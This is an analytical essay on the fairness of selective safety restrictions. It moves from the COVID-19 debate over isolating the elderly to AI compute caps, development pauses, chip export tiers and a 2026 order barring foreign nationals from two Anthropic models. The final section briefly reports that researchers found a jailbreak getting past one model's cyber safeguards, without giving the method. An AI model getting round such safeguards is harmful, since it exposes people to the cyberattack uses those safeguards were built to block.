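In the spring of 2020 many governments ordered almost everyone to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19, although the disease was far more dangerous to some people than to others. In *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic*, Cameron, Williams and colleagues (2021) cite an estimated risk of death of 0.004 per cent for an infected person aged 20 to 24 and 7 per cent for one over 85, 1,750 times as high. Turkey kept people over 65 at home for a long period so that younger people could go out and work. Contributors to the *Journal of Medical Ethics* argued at length about whether such a rule is unjust. Theirs is the most developed debate on whether a safety restriction should fall on everyone or on one group.

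### The case for isolating the old

Savulescu and Cameron (2020), in *Why lockdown of the elderly is not ageist*, proposed ending the general lockdown and isolating only the elderly until there was a vaccine, a treatment or enough immunity in the population. They did not specify a minimum age. They compared the policy to breast cancer screening, which governments offer to women and not to men because women are much more likely to get the disease. They thought using sex as a proxy for risk would become unjust if a genetic test predicted the disease better. In their view, age was the best available proxy for who would become seriously ill with COVID-19.

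David Blunkett, a former British home secretary, objected that pensioners do not spread the virus more than anyone else. Savulescu and Cameron reply that old people endanger others because they are more likely to need a hospital bed if they catch the virus, and other patients suffer if the hospitals fill up. They admit that lockdown is compulsory and screening is not, but argue that if coercion is bad, it is better to coerce fewer people. Lord Bingham rejected that argument in the Belmarsh case. Savulescu and Cameron also argue that isolation protects the old themselves and that a general lockdown would confine them anyway. They conclude that keeping the young at home as well is levelling down.

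Cameron and colleagues, including Savulescu, set out a more careful procedure. The government first compares the good and harm each option does to the whole population. It then separately assesses the burden a restriction places on each person it covers, using the idea of easy rescue. In the philosopher Peter Singer's example, a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will get her clothes muddy. If the burden on a person is small and the benefit to others is large, she has a duty to help, and the state has a stronger case for making her do so. Savulescu (2023), in *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic*, extends this duty to groups whose members can together provide a large benefit with a small burden on each. He uses it to limit what the state may impose on anyone, though he would allow heavier burdens for a disease as deadly as Ebola.

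Cameron and colleagues weigh the freedom that people over 50 lose in a lockdown against the protection they gain, and find a net benefit or at most a small net burden. People under 50 gain much less protection, and closing schools harms children's development. Locking down the young may therefore be a "difficult rescue", even if it would save more lives.

Six months at home is a much heavier burden than muddy clothes, and it counts as small only because the government subtracts the safety the person gains. If she would rather see her grandchildren and take the risk, that subtraction reflects the government's view of what is good for her, not her own. Keeping hospital beds free is then the only reason to confine her, and the burden on her is large.

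Even a restriction that passes both steps could be unjust discrimination, so Cameron and colleagues also apply the four limbs of proportionality to the unequal treatment itself. Their argument has difficulty with the third limb, necessity, because they concede that isolating the old is not strictly necessary to reduce deaths, since measures that apply to everyone would also reduce them. They reply that the aim can be seen as keeping the people most at risk from catching the virus. But once a government defines its aim that way, a selective rule passes almost automatically. The British government could have passed the third limb in the Belmarsh case in the same way, by describing its aim as protection from foreign suspects.

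The philosopher Kao, in *Justifiable discrimination?*, also thinks the test needs revising, and rejects selective restrictions. Kao reconstructs the argument for them as depending on the premise that they do the most good without placing unreasonable burdens on the most vulnerable people. That premise is partly factual, and the evidence for it comes from a model.

### What the model assumed

In *Optimising social mixing strategies achieving COVID-19 herd immunity while minimising mortality*, Ragonnet, Briffoteaux and colleagues (2020), again including Savulescu, simulated the epidemic in Britain and five other European countries. They varied how much each age group could mix for six or 12 months from 1 October 2020, and searched for the pattern with the fewest deaths that would let the country lift all restrictions afterwards without a new wave. This requires herd immunity, where enough people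 are immune that the virus can no longer spread widely. The model has no vaccine, so people become immune only by catching the virus, and fewest die if the young catch it. In the best pattern, people between 15 and 49 mix almost normally, while contacts of people over 50 fall steeply, in some groups by as much as 90 per cent. The share of British people who have ever had the virus rises from 9 to 41 per cent.

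| Britain from 1 October 2020 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Model, no restrictions, 15 months | 469,900 |
| Model, best restrictions by place (such as schools and workplaces), 15 months | 91,000 |
| Model, best restrictions by age, 15 months | 47,800 |
| Actual deaths up to 4 April 2021, about six months | 84,845 |

Cameron and colleagues stress the tenfold difference between their estimates of 470,000 deaths with no restrictions and 47,000 with the best restrictions by age. But the baseline is a country where people mix as they did before the pandemic, so the comparison does not show whether isolating the old is better than a general lockdown. Ragonnet and colleagues write that strict restrictions on everyone would "undoubtedly" lead to fewer deaths from COVID-19 than their own plan.

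The comparison with the actual death toll is more impressive, because by April 2021 deaths in all six countries had already exceeded the model's projections. But it compares a best case with a real policy. Britain's first lockdown cut contacts by an estimated 74 per cent, and the plan needs cuts of up to 90 per cent, although masks and distancing could provide some of that reduction. If no group could cut its contacts by more than 80 per cent, deaths would be 30 to 65 per cent higher. For Britain that suggests between 62,000 and 79,000 deaths, which would remove 40 to 85 per cent of the plan's advantage over the April toll. The real toll kept rising after April. The model also predates that winter's more transmissible variants, which would have made either policy deadlier.

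The main projections also assume that people who recover stay immune. If immunity lasted only six months on average and governments did nothing more, deaths at the peak of the next wave would be more than twice as high as in the first. In four of the six countries, including Britain, even the best pattern would need more hospital beds than the first wave did, although the policy's main justification is protecting hospitals. Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Transmission dynamics reveal the impracticality of COVID-19 herd immunity strategies*, were more critical. In their own simulation of Britain, they found that a government would have to keep adjusting its restrictions for a long time, with little room for error, and that the effects depended on quantities nobody had measured well.

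The model gives good reason to think that if the virus is going to spread anyway, it is much better for young people to catch it than old people. But waiting for a vaccine was better still for a government that could hold out, and Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, two months into the plan.

### Is a general lockdown levelling down?

Hughes, in *Lockdown and levelling down*, replies that a general lockdown is not levelling down, because it makes the old better off than a selective one would. If the young also stay at home, fewer people carry the virus, so an old woman is safer when she goes shopping or a carer visits her. Infections may also fall sooner, far enough for her to go out freely. The young lose and the old gain, as when a government spreads a burden over 1,000 people instead of leaving it on 50.

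Hughes is right about this, and some of the evidence comes from Savulescu's later work. In 2023 Savulescu accepted that locking down all age groups would have saved more lives, although he repeated the charge of levelling down in the same chapter. Hughes's claim that the old would get out sooner is less certain. In the model, their isolation can end after six months, while a country that suppresses the virus might need repeated lockdowns until it has a vaccine.

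Apart from the charge of levelling down, the two sides disagree about how much the young should give up for the old. Savulescu asks whether keeping 100 people aged 85 alive for another year would be worth 20,000 cases of severe depression. Hughes accepts that a general lockdown may do more harm in total, but thinks the priority view could still justify it if the old are worse off. They may be lonelier than the young, and a year of lockdown could be all the time they have left. Savulescu replies that priority for the worst off is not absolute, and that lockdowns also hit many of the poorest people hardest.

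It is also unclear who is worse off. Motorniak, Savulescu and Giubilini (2023) argue in *Reelin' In The Years* that the old have fewer years left only because they have already lived more of them, in freedom. The answer depends on whether we compare people at one time or over their whole lives, a choice Parfit described. In April 2020 an 80-year-old in lockdown was probably worse off than a 20-year-old. Over their whole lives, the 20-year-old could easily be worse off, particularly if she lost a year of education and her first job. The general lockdown is much harder to defend if we compare whole lives.

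*Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) defends levelling down itself. It argues that sharing a lockdown affirms people's equal moral worth, which can matter more than some gains in well-being. It also argues that some uses of free movement are not important enough to justify leaving the old to suffer alone. This argument is persuasive for closing restaurants but much less so for closing schools.

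Savulescu and Cameron think symbols of equality have some value. Savulescu recalls airport staff at Heathrow sending his 82-year-old mother through a body scanner, although the chance that she was a terrorist was close to zero. Scanning everybody avoids stigmatising anyone, and exposes each passenger to only a tiny risk of cancer. A general lockdown does far more harm, so its symbolic value would have to be far greater to justify it.

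### Cruelty, consent and care homes

Lawrence and Harris call a lockdown of the old unnecessary, cruel and discriminatory. Old people depend more on meeting others in person, and some will die before their families can visit again. Lawrence and Harris follow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for whom equality means treating everyone with the same concern and respect, not giving everyone the same burden. They say the general lockdown was never meant to make everyone equally miserable, and compare it to a firebreak, which has to be wide enough to stop the fire and should be as short as possible.

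They also ask why a government that must single out one group should not choose the young. Ragonnet and colleagues themselves say that young and middle-aged adults have more contacts and contribute disproportionately to the spread. Savulescu reports a similar objection from the philosopher Frances Kamm, that we would not lock up potential murder victims instead of murderers, even if that were cheaper and prevented more deaths. He replies only that human rights, among other things, may further limit such policies. He could have added that old people who fall ill endanger others by taking up hospital beds, but he limits that argument to extreme emergencies because otherwise it would let the state coerce smokers and skiers. It can therefore justify isolating the old only while hospitals are close to their limit.

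Lawrence and Harris would let old people decide whether to isolate. But those who refuse and fall ill still need hospital beds. Savulescu and Cameron considered letting people take the risk if they gave up some of their rights to health care, but doubted that anyone would enforce such an agreement. Motorniak and colleagues complain that critics compare a selective lockdown with no lockdown at all, when a general one would make old people just as lonely. This is a fair reply to the point about loneliness, but not to the proposal to make isolation voluntary. Motorniak and colleagues also think that the people at greatest risk were probably isolating already. If so, compulsion adds less than the model suggests, and a government should first try delivering food and paying older workers to stay at home.

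Care homes are a problem for any plan to isolate the old, because residents need help from staff who live among everyone else. Nix (2021), in *Canadian perspective on ageism and selective lockdown*, argues that locking down residents while the public goes free lets the public's wider liberties undermine the residents' basic ones. He adds that it discriminates against people for disadvantages extrinsic to them, which presumably include the home's crowded rooms and shared staff. Savulescu and Cameron suggested isolating the staff too, but that would heavily burden workers who are often young and badly paid, and who would gain little protection from it. By 2023 Motorniak and colleagues conceded that completely isolating the old, which the modelling had assumed, was unlikely to be feasible.

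### Chinatown, Victoria and the Melbourne housing blocks

Cameron and colleagues compare three places where the authorities restricted one group more than others. In 1900, after a suspected plague death in San Francisco's Chinatown, the city let white residents leave and blockaded the Chinese residents inside. This was plainly wrong, because ethnicity had no effect on the spread of the disease. In 2020, the Australian state of Victoria had much stricter rules than the rest of the country. Cameron and colleagues don't think this was unjust to Victorians, because the virus was more common there.

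In the third and harder case, also from Australia, the authorities ordered residents of densely populated public housing in Melbourne to stay home for more than a week. The residents were more likely to have the virus and to pass it on, so the rule matched the risk as closely as Victoria's did. But they were at greater risk because they were poor and lived close together, and confining them added to the disadvantage they already faced. Cameron and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition to the four limbs of proportionality: a group's higher risk should not be the direct result of social inequality.

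They think the old meet this condition, because the body weakens with age in any society. Savulescu and Cameron had already used a similar argument against isolating ethnic minorities, whose higher risk they attributed partly to social disadvantage. Motorniak and colleagues add that risk differs much less between ethnic groups than between age groups. Black Americans with COVID-19 were about twice as likely as white Americans to be hospitalized, while people over 65 died at 62 times the rate of younger people. Age also differs from ethnicity in that everyone who lives long enough becomes old.

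The line between direct and indirect results of inequality is blurred. Obesity raises the risk from some diseases and is more common among the poor, but it is not simply a result of poverty. In such cases Cameron and colleagues want the government to offset the extra disadvantage or, if it can't, not to apply the restriction selectively. The condition also leaves open what to do about a real outbreak. If the authorities had left the Melbourne residents alone, the virus might have spread through the buildings and killed some of them. Offering hotel rooms to anyone in a crowded flat would have addressed the cause of the risk. It seems best to read the condition as requiring the state to spend more before it confines people whom inequality has put in danger, and not as forbidding it to act.

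### From the old to people barred from AI

Savulescu and Cameron's strongest argument is that isolation protects the old themselves, whereas most AI restrictions don't protect the people they restrict. They contrast the old with a young man whom airport staff pick out as a possible terrorist, who gains nothing from the extra screening. Likewise, a foreign researcher who loses access to a frontier model is no safer than the citizens who keep it. The main exception is rules for minors. New York's chatbot law restricts teenagers for their own protection, and everyone is young for a while, so the comparison with the old is close.

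For everyone else, the loss itself has to be small, because they get no special protection to offset it. Someone who drafts emails with a frontier model loses little by switching to last year's version, so asking her to switch is an easy rescue if it prevents a serious attack, but asking a scientist to abandon five years of work is not. Savulescu also says the burden should fall on the smallest group sufficient for the purpose, or on a group chosen fairly. He adapts an example of Parfit's in which people give water to wounded men in a desert, and argues that those with five pints should give before those with two. In the earlier example with two million users and 30 attackers, the smallest-group rule favours checking users one by one, which cuts off about 20,000 harmless people, over barring a group that contains almost a million.

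Almost anyone can catch a virus and pass it on without knowing, so keeping an ordinary person at home removes a little risk. Deliberate misuse of AI comes from only a few people. In the example, 1,999,970 of the two million users would never attack anyone, and barring them achieves nothing unless somebody steals their accounts. A blanket ban on using a model is therefore harder to defend than a blanket lockdown. Accidents in AI development are more like infection, because a well-meaning developer may build a dangerous system without realising it, so a cap on everyone's training runs is more like a general lockdown than a ban on users is.

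Hughes's reply applies only partly to AI restrictions. Extending a ban from the first group of users to the second would stop ten more attackers, so, like a general lockdown, it would not be levelling down. But it would not restore the first group's access any sooner, whereas a general lockdown might have freed the old earlier.

Kamm's objection counts in favour of AI restrictions because they target possible attackers. The equivalent of locking down the old would be ordering hospitals with outdated software off the internet while everyone else kept the tools for attacking them. However, most members of a restricted nationality are not attackers either, so a ban on all of them still needs a good reason for using nationality as a proxy.

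The defenders of selective lockdown would probably reject that proxy if the difference in risk were small. They refused to isolate men, who made up 55 per cent of deaths in England and Wales, and thought a doubled risk of hospital treatment too weak a reason for a rule based on race. In the example, members of the barred group are also twice as likely as others to be attackers. The condition about social inequality could matter too. If smugglers get chips out of a poor country because it cannot afford enough customs inspectors, a richer country that follows Cameron and colleagues should consider paying for inspectors before it restricts sales there.

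Savulescu and Cameron defended isolation for up to a year, ending once a vaccine or enough immunity arrived. Their reasoning could support a selective ban in the weeks after someone discovers that a model can help people build weapons, while the developer works on a fix. It gives much less support to a rule with no end date, because the losses grow every year and an easy rescue can become a difficult one.

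## Who loses from compute limits and pauses in development

A ten-year worldwide ban on training more capable AI models would apply equally to American and Indonesian companies, but it would burden some people more than others. If better models would have led to a cure for heart failure, a 20-year-old patient might live to see the ban end, while an 80-year-old patient probably wouldn't.

### How long should people wait?

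In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people should want to delay superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at almost everything. Bostrom is a philosopher known for warning that such an AI could wipe out humanity. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

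The first version of the model ignores timing. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33 per cent.

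The next version lets people wait. About 2.5 per cent of them die of ordinary causes in each year of waiting, but safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18 per cent, a gain of two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people miss a launch that had an 80 per cent chance of saving them, which is also a loss of two points. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only about eight months. In general, the best delay in years is

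(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a tenth a year), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. With these numbers, that happens whenever the initial risk is below about 19 per cent.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. People may care less about the distant future, so he discounts future years by 3 per cent a year. The centuries they might gain then count for much less, which makes waiting more attractive. Life after a successful launch may also be better than life now, which favours launching sooner. Ten extra years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would live for 1,390. Economists call this concave utility, and it makes people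 more cautious about gambling with the years they already have. The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a risk that falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the refinements of the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Best delay, initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths while waiting, falling risk | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
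| Discount of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Concave utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The speed of safety research matters as much as the initial risk. In the simplest version with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best delay falls from 9.4 years to 3.9 if the risk halves every year, because the safety work is finished sooner. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces it so little that launching at once is best.

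Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing the system widely. A pause at that stage adds more safety for each month that sick people have to wait.

### Why the old, the sick and the poor lose most

The 40 years are an average, and people with much more or less time left to live should want very different delays. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the basic formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. If both groups must wait the 9.4 years that suit the average person, about three in five people in the first will die before the launch, compared with one in seven in the second.

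Poverty has a similar effect. People whose lives are hard give up less if the launch fails and may gain more if it succeeds. In the version where success adds only 20 years, someone whose life would also become ten times as good could accept a 93 per cent risk of failure instead of 33 per cent. Poor people also tend to die sooner. Populations in poor countries are younger, which narrows the gap in remaining years, but Bostrom thinks some gap remains. He therefore concludes that giving priority to the badly off favours an even earlier launch.

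This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off, which was also disputed in the debate on lockdowns. Bostrom rejects the view that old people are better off because they have already had more years. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. Bostrom prefers to compare the total length of people's lives. By that measure, people of about 80 are the worst off in rich countries, because the young can expect decades of medical progress.

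On another view, a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The best delay would then be much longer, since the old would have little to gain and the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom replies that old age seems to have little value only because illness and loneliness often come with it. Even so, when researchers asked hospital patients over 80 how much of one more year of life they would trade for perfect health, over two in three offered a month or less.

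These are good replies, but Bostrom assigns priority according to how long people would live without superintelligence. On the ex post view, priority depends on how lives actually turn out, and the worst off in the model are the children who die in a failed launch after perhaps six years of life. Giving their loss extra weight favours a longer delay. The priority view therefore supports a shorter delay only if one applies it to people's prospects beforehand.

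### What the model leaves out

The old and the poor would also die in a failed launch. The model includes this, but it gives the same result for a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies as for a launch that is certain to kill one person in five, because people alive today lose the same number of expected years in both cases. The risk to everyone wrongs no one more than anyone else, but it might end human history. The launch certain to kill one person in five would be an atrocity against the people it killed, but the survivors could rebuild and have children.

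The basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* excludes future people by design, and including them changes the result drastically. In the comments on the paper, a reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best time to wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to about 6, and people alive today could still expect 1,008 years of life. But about a quarter of them would die during the wait, most of them old or ill, so the sacrifice would not be a tenth for everyone.

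Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model also ignores what living people want. Most of them care about more than their own well-being, and he thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom wrote that he doesn't claim it is correct to count only existing people, and that the patient in the surgery example would presumably make the final decision.

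Haggstrom's demand is reasonable for a gamble with everyone's life, but it doesn't settle what a majority owes to the people who die during a pause. A 25-year-old who votes to wait ten years risks much less than her grandmother. Bostrom notes that such a pause could last indefinitely if the people in charge are never very old or very sick. Each new group of officials would have good personal reasons to wait a little longer.

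The gains may also fail to come, or may not reach the people who need them most. Bostrom's calculations assume that every survivor gets the full benefit, and he doesn't consider which countries and people would gain more. Suppose success adds 20 years of life, but a poor woman has only a one in ten chance of getting the treatment. Her expected gain is two years, so the highest risk she should accept drops from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the treatment added 1,360 years, she could accept a risk of 77 per cent with the same chance of getting it. The claim that the poor should want to hurry therefore depends on either a huge medical breakthrough or a fair distribution of a modest one, and a government can't promise either.

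A government that imposes a pause can help the people who lose most from it by exempting narrow AI tools for drug research and spending more on medicine for the diseases of old age. Bostrom calculates that if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years would harm them no more than waiting ten years does now.

### Decades without progress, or two years without service

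Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a far longer pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon. They want governments to build the means to stop advanced AI development worldwide, and eventually to use them until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which could take decades. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 53 per cent of people now alive would die during a 30-year halt. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI as a drawback of halting.

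Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. If the initial risk is 95 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting 15.5 years is also optimal in Bostrom's basic model, even though nearly a third of people would die in that time. An old person who thinks an early launch would almost certainly kill her has little reason to complain about a pause, but if she thinks the risk is 10 per cent, she will see the same pause as condemning her to death.

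A pause can also be hard on people in good health. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and developing stronger models. Under one policy, the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development plan about a year late. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so work that would have taken half of the laboratory's compute a year earlier now takes only an eighth. The laboratory puts the rest into more safety research.

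This policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service, but they lose the service's entire value during the first two years. A bank can probably go back to its old software for that long, while a start-up whose product runs on the model goes bankrupt, so the 13 per cent figure describes neither burden well. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, a milder version of the policy would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent over five years. The risk figures come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

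Gan also describes a pause during which all compute goes to customers. Start-ups would benefit, but nobody would use the time to make AI safer. A better compromise would keep a basic service running for customers who depend on it, though this would make the delay somewhat longer.

### Three tiers of countries

A pause treats countries alike, at least in its wording, but export controls on chips do not. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Gupta and Reddie (2026) explain in *The LLM Mirage* that it sorted countries into three tiers. Trusted allies got easy access to advanced chips, countries of concern faced strict denials, and the rest received quotas of computing power. The framework also covered exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Cairo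 Review's *Silicon Borders* reports that it restricted exports to all but 18 countries.

A country's place in an alliance is a crude proxy for the danger that its hospitals and universities pose. National quotas can also be unfair among the countries that get them. If a country of 200 million people and a country of five million may each import 10,000 chips, the larger country gets a fortieth as many chips per person.

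Within four months the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, because it burdened American industry and damaged diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie point out that the department didn't discuss the dangers the framework was supposed to prevent. They see this as a sign that the government had never clearly defined those dangers, so the rule became something to bargain over. In December 2025 the same administration approved sales of powerful chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

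The countries with quotas got relief for reasons that had little to do with their complaint, and such relief is easy to take back. The November 2026 rule that formally repealed the framework still burdens five countries. Its advantage over the quotas is that the government gave a reason specific to those five, the risk of diversion. They can dispute that reason or try to remove it with better customs checks. It would have been harder to escape the quotas, because a country can't easily become one of America's oldest allies. The rule also burdens far fewer countries than the quotas would have, but that alone doesn't make it fairer.

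The Cairo Review presents three arguments that chip controls are unjust to poorer countries. First, trade should benefit everyone involved, and these rules favour countries already ahead. Second, the controls are severely coercive, and people can't be expected to accept severe coercion that nobody can justify to them. Third, compute is becoming as essential as energy or water in an economy on which all countries depend, so countries should share it fairly. The opposing security argument is that an American lead gives developers time to be careful, which could make everyone safer, including people who can't buy chips.

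If the security argument is right, a Brazilian company gets some safety in return for its loss. That depends on the controls working, and there is reason to doubt that they work well. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, and Chinese developers trained strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips they were allowed to buy. Milder measures can also be enough. In the 1980s the Pentagon opposed selling India a supercomputer because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. After years of debate, the United States let India buy a mid-powered one.

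### Does a compute threshold ration access by wealth?

Within a country, governments can limit AI development by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie argue that such thresholds, though based on computing power rather than wealth, distribute privileges and burdens according to capital. Large companies can afford the required reports, secure buildings and outside tests, while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often can't.

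Gupta and Reddie also think compute is a bad proxy for danger. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Someone in China compiled a set of images for training a model to find the radars and missiles on American and allied destroyers, and training that model wouldn't take a giant data centre either. A compute threshold misses such systems and may catch a huge, harmless model. Gupta and Reddie would regulate systems according to their users' intent and their tested capabilities.

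The argument about capital is convincing for chip quotas, because they hold back countries and laboratories that have few chips. It is weaker for duties that apply only above a high compute threshold. A university that can't afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to file any reports, so the rule burdens only its richest competitors. If the threshold stays fixed, however, the rule can burden less wealthy laboratories over time. The compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a laboratory whose largest model uses a sixteenth of the threshold would reach it in two years, perhaps without becoming rich or dangerous.

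A revenue threshold protects small developers more directly. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). If compliance costs $5 million a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of such a company's revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Unlike rationing by wealth, the threshold places the duties on the companies that can best bear them.

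Revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute, though. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion but has no customers could train a very dangerous model and still fall below New York's revenue threshold. A rival that sells a safer model could then make Justice Jackson's complaint that the law exempts someone who poses the same danger. It would be better to apply the duties to anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold and have the state pay part of the cost for developers with little revenue.

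Compute is also easier to verify than intent, as Gupta and Reddie largely concede, because officials can count physical chips. Gan cites research finding that governments can detect and monitor large amounts of compute and can tell training apart from serving customers. Counting chips is also less intrusive than investigating people. Regulators can test what a model can do only after it has been trained, which is too late if the training itself is dangerous. A regularly updated compute threshold is therefore a defensible proxy when limiting development. The argument for using compute to limit who may use a finished model is much weaker, because regulators can test the model directly.

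### Countries that start with little compute

The chips needed to train and run frontier models are in a handful of rich countries. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, adopt the terms "Compute North" for these countries and "Compute South" for those that have to rent chips from them. The leading developers are nearly all American or Chinese, and second-tier developers, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, are also in wealthy countries. According to The Cairo Review, three American companies control about 65 per cent of the world market for cloud services that host AI.

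The halt that Barnett and Scher want would rely on controls on specialised chips, so it would need some kind of global compute cap. They count international legitimacy among its advantages, but whether poor countries would consider it legitimate depends on how the treaty defined the cap. One option is to limit the size of any single training run. A country with few chips would lose nothing at first, because none of its projects come close to the limit, and the leading countries could not move further ahead by training larger models. But it could object that in future, companies in the North could go on selling the powerful models they had already trained, while nobody in the South would be allowed to build a competitor above the limit.

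A cap on the total number of chips is harder to divide. Suppose three countries have 100 million people each, and a treaty halves the world's stock of one million advanced chips.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips before the treaty | 900,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone gives up half | 450,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Equal allowance per person | 166,667 | 166,667 | 166,667 |

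If every country gives up half its chips, country A loses 90 times as many as country C. Country C still has the stronger complaint, because it did little to create the danger and the treaty would make its disadvantage permanent. Its researchers may also lose the country's only large cluster, while those in A still have plenty. An equal allowance per person avoids this, but it doesn't give country C the money to buy chips. The treaty could let C lease its unused allowance to A, which would bring in about $157 million a year at an annual price of $1,000 per chip. The world total would stay the same, but most of the compute would end up in country A again, so the treaty would still need a limit on single training runs.

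Countries with little compute may want a treaty even on poor terms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine whether pausing superintelligence goes against a state's interests, and finds that this depends mainly on how harmful losing control of the technology would be. A country like C has almost no chance of winning a race but would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, so it has a strong reason to sign. Because it would be worse off without any treaty, richer countries could offer it less than a fair share.

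Shared access would answer part of the South's complaint. The treaty could require companies in the North to offer their existing models at cost to hospitals, schools and universities in the South. That would replace many of the lost benefits, but the users would still depend on the suppliers. The Cairo Review considers cloud access the most effective means of control, because a supplier can withdraw it at any time, whereas nobody can take back a chip. A fair treaty would therefore have to limit the reasons for which a supplier may cut off a country. It could also let neighbouring countries pool their allowances in a shared research centre, which The Cairo Review recommends for the Middle East and North Africa.

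Countries that lose from a compute cap could also be compensated with money. Irwin and his co-authors propose a tax on AI use that each government would collect where the customer is, not where the data centre is. At a rate of 10 per cent, a country whose consumers spend $100 million a year on AI services would receive $10 million. The tax was designed to deal with unemployment and shrinking public revenue, and it is poorly suited to compensating countries for a cap. Companies might pass the tax on to their customers, so that people in the South would pay for their own compensation. A country that barely uses AI because it has been shut out would get almost nothing. A levy on the companies that keep the largest clusters, distributed to countries by population, would do more for those held back by the cap.

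## Restrictions by nationality and country

The order that the US government sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 is the clearest case so far of an AI safety restriction based on nationality. It barred foreign nationals everywhere from two frontier models. A limit on chip sales applies to places and companies, so a Malaysian engineer can avoid it by taking a job in California, but the order would still have applied to her there.

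### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, both versions of the same underlying system, three days earlier. The public one, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer so that vetted organisations could use it to find and repair software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and both models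 were offline by 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order could apply to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to her home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that citizens and lawful residents do not count as foreign. In export law, "lawful resident" means a permanent resident. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore have kept access, but a British banker in New York on a work visa would have lost it, as would an Anthropic engineer on the same visa.

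Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

### The reasons officials gave

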